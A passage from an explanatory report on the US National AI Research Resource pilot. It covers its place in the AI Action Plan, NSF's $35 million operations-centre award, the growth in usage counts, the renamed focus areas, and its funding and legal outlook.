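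The plan mentions NAIRR in a section on open-source and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House considered these models essential for academic research, but researchers need computing power to work with them. It made three recommendations involving NAIRR:

- Work with leading technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the pilot.
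- Lay the groundwork for a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability", so that AI resources reach more researchers and educators.
- Use the pilot, along with NIST and the White House science office, to help develop a financial market for computing. Users could then buy computing time as traders buy commodities, for immediate or later delivery, without signing long contracts with a large cloud company.

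All three are under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and the White House attached no money to them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the plan's main proposals as "just that — proposals". Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out other parts of the plan, covering data centre permits, AI exports and the political neutrality of models the government buys.

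NSF still responded quickly. Brian Stone, the chief of staff, who was running the agency in the absence of a director, promised in an NSF statement on the plan that the "next phase" of NAIRR would be among several initiatives unveiled "over the coming weeks".

His timing was about right. The pilot opened a call for larger projects on 1 August, in which Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. A month later NSF began looking for an organisation to run NAIRR.

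Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found that NAIRR had widened access to computing but that the government had not created the financial market. It counted seven recommendations as having a completed public output and 54 as partly implemented.

### Past the planned end date

NSF published its call for proposals (NSF 25-546) on 2 September 2025. It offered one award of up to $35 million, for up to five years, to an organisation that would set up the NAIRR Operations Center (NAIRR-OC). Applicants had to send a letter of intent by 15 December and a full proposal by 4 February 2026.

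The second deadline fell 11 days after the pilot's two-year term ran out, so NSF could not have chosen an operator before the term ended. NSF told applicants that the winner would work alongside the existing pilot teams and take over from them in stages, so it clearly expected the pilot to continue. By this time the pilot had 14 federal agencies besides NSF and 28 private partners, up from 10 and 25 at the launch.

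The NAIRR Pilot did not close in January 2026. On 20 January it opened its "sandboxes", isolated environments in which newcomers can experiment with AI. That spring it was still inviting requests for research computing and classroom tools, and recruiting volunteers to review them. In its *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), AAU, an association of research universities, named the pilot as one of two major initiatives in NSF's AI spending.

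NSF seems to have let the pilot's end date pass without setting a new one. By July 2026 it was describing NAIRR as "initially established as a pilot" and writing about the pilot phase in the past tense, although applicants still had to go to the pilot's website. This makes it hard to say whether the pilot has ended or to give an end date, but the service did not stop.

### What the operations centre does

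NSF gave the award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the NAIRR-OC with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego centre, also directs the NAIRR-OC. Maytal Dahan, whose guide for applicants appeared earlier in the year, is another of its leaders.

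The centre will coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that supply resources. It will also train and support users, run a forum where they can give feedback, and build a single national website for NAIRR. NSF set this timetable in the solicitation:

| Time after the award | What the centre must do |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Submit detailed plans for its first two years |
| 12 months | Replace the pilot's website, and submit a plan for handling allocations and user support |
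| 24 months | Finish taking over the pilot's work where appropriate, and undergo a review by NSF |

If the deadlines are counted from the announcement, the new website is due by September 2027 and the review in September 2028. Until the handover, separately funded teams will keep reviewing requests and supporting users.

The money pays for operations. NSF ruled out using it to carry out research, to buy or run the machines that researchers use, or to hold competitions for new resources. For example, a team that wants 50,000 GPU-hours on Anvil will eventually apply through the centre's website and may get help from the centre's staff, but Purdue will still run Anvil.

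The award averages $7 million a year, which is small by the standards of the original plan. The NAIRR Task Force had budgeted about $350 million over six years, or roughly $58 million a year, for everything other than computing, data and similar resources, and most of that was for the body running the service. The comparison is slightly unfair because the pilot's existing teams have their own funding, but the centre's budget can still fairly be called "lean".

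New machines and data have to come from outside the centre. NSF says the centre will coordinate with a separate NSF programme that helps states and regions expand access to computing, and with two others that deal with scientific data. In a statement on the Genesis Mission, the White House's initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, NSF announced over $80 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for AI-ready datasets.

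The centre was still at an early stage in November 2026. In a Newsweek opinion piece, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) wrote about its work in the future tense. He suggested that NSF use the centre to test ways for universities to lend each other spare computing time. A university would give its own researchers priority and get something in return for the electricity and staff time, such as access to the finished model.

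### How many people have used it

The published counts rise steadily, but they do not all measure the same thing. The December 2025 figure is from the pilot's website, as reported in Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*.

| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | More than 340 research projects | NAIRR Pilot |
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams | NSF |
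| December 2025 | Nearly 600 research projects | Government Technology |
| July 2026 | More than 600 research projects | NSF |
| 1 September 2026 | Over 800 research projects | NSF |
| 1 September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Bruch |

The last two figures came out on the same day. NSF counted research projects, while Bruch counted research teams and educators, so Bruch's larger figure presumably includes people who got resources for teaching. There were 36 classroom awards by April 2025, and about 100 by September 2026 would be plausible. Both NSF's and Bruch's figures are rounded, and neither source explained the difference.

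NSF has not always distinguished research teams from educators in its counts. In September 2025, it gave the figure "over 400" for research teams in its news release, but for research teams and educators together in the solicitation.

The reported number of projects rose from 600 to 800 between July and September 2026, but the actual growth was probably more gradual. The pilot had already reached nearly 600 projects by December 2025, so the July figure on NSF's web page was likely out of date. The Wilson Center repeated the older figure in late August, a few days before NSF published the new one.

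The amount of computing people received varies a lot, and none of these counts measures it. *Faculty receive support for AI-related projects from new pilot program* (2025), a news item from the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, gives three examples. Yun Huang received $15,000 in computing for tools that help students ask better questions, and Haohan Wang received $90,000 for AI agents that process genetic data. Jiaqi Ma got 4,000 hours on nodes of Vista, a machine in Texas, to study how individual pieces of training data affect a model.

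Feng Liu of Stevens Institute of Technology, who works on locating the part of the brain that causes epileptic seizures, told Government Technology that the pilot had cut the time his group needed to train a model from a few weeks to a few days. But Sandra Gesing, who heads an association of research software engineers, said that many researchers did not know which resource to try. The pilot has widened access but has not ended the GPU shortage that led to it.

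### Changes in the pilot's aims

NSF has renamed two of the pilot's four focus areas. NAIRR Open is now NAIRR for Research, and NAIRR Software is now NAIRR Data and Models, which covers datasets and models as well as software. NAIRR Secure and NAIRR Classroom have kept their names.

The description of NAIRR Classroom has changed too. In March 2025, University of Arizona's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025), an account of the pilot's first annual meeting, described Classroom as "aimed at broadening participation". NSF now says Classroom's purpose is to develop an "AI-ready workforce", although this still includes outreach to new communities.

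In the solicitation, NSF gave NAIRR four goals:

- to speed up AI research and discoveries made with AI
- to expand the AI workforce
- to increase the capacity and use of public and private resources
- to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust"

The last goal is close to the "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" that the first call favoured. Work of this kind has continued. In April 2026 the NAIRR Pilot featured Hubble, an open-source tool for studying how language models memorise their training data. Hubble's developers had used the pilot's resources.

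The new wording suits an administration that wants American dominance in AI and dislikes diversity programmes. The review that Trump ordered in January 2025 may have led to some of these changes, but NSF could equally have made them on its own to keep the White House's support. Either way, NSF changed how it described the pilot and kept the basic service.

### Whether NAIRR is now permanent

NSF describes NAIRR as "sustained" and "long-term", which is more accurate than Government Executive's report that it was becoming a "permanent part" of NSF's infrastructure. The award lasts five years, with a review after two. NSF may renew it for another five, but both renewal and continued funding depend on the agency's priorities, the centre's performance and the money available. The companies' contributions are voluntary.

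Congress could give NAIRR a firmer legal basis by enacting the CREATE AI Act. The bill passed the House Science Committee in 2024, and members reintroduced it in 2025. In January 2026 it was still a bill that "would formally establish the NAIRR", according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). NSF mentioned no new law when it announced the centre in September, so Congress appears not to have required anyone to run NAIRR yet.

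NSF could continue NAIRR beyond 2025 under its existing powers and budget, and it is also free to stop. Stringer wrote in April 2025 that this decision would take an act of Congress, which turned out to be wrong.

The larger risk is probably funding. For 2026, Trump asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. He then asked for about $4.0 billion for 2027, a cut of 54.7 per cent according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). That request only starts negotiations with Congress, which had just rejected a similar one.

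Even a deep cut to NSF's budget might spare the centre, which costs little and belongs to a field the administration favours. Zhang (2025) noted in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* that NSF's 2026 budget request would have added AI funding in many directorates while cutting their overall budgets by 40 to 75 per cent. But NAIRR also relies on university supercomputers that NSF pays for separately. If NSF had to shut some of them down, the centre could stay open but have much less computing time to offer.
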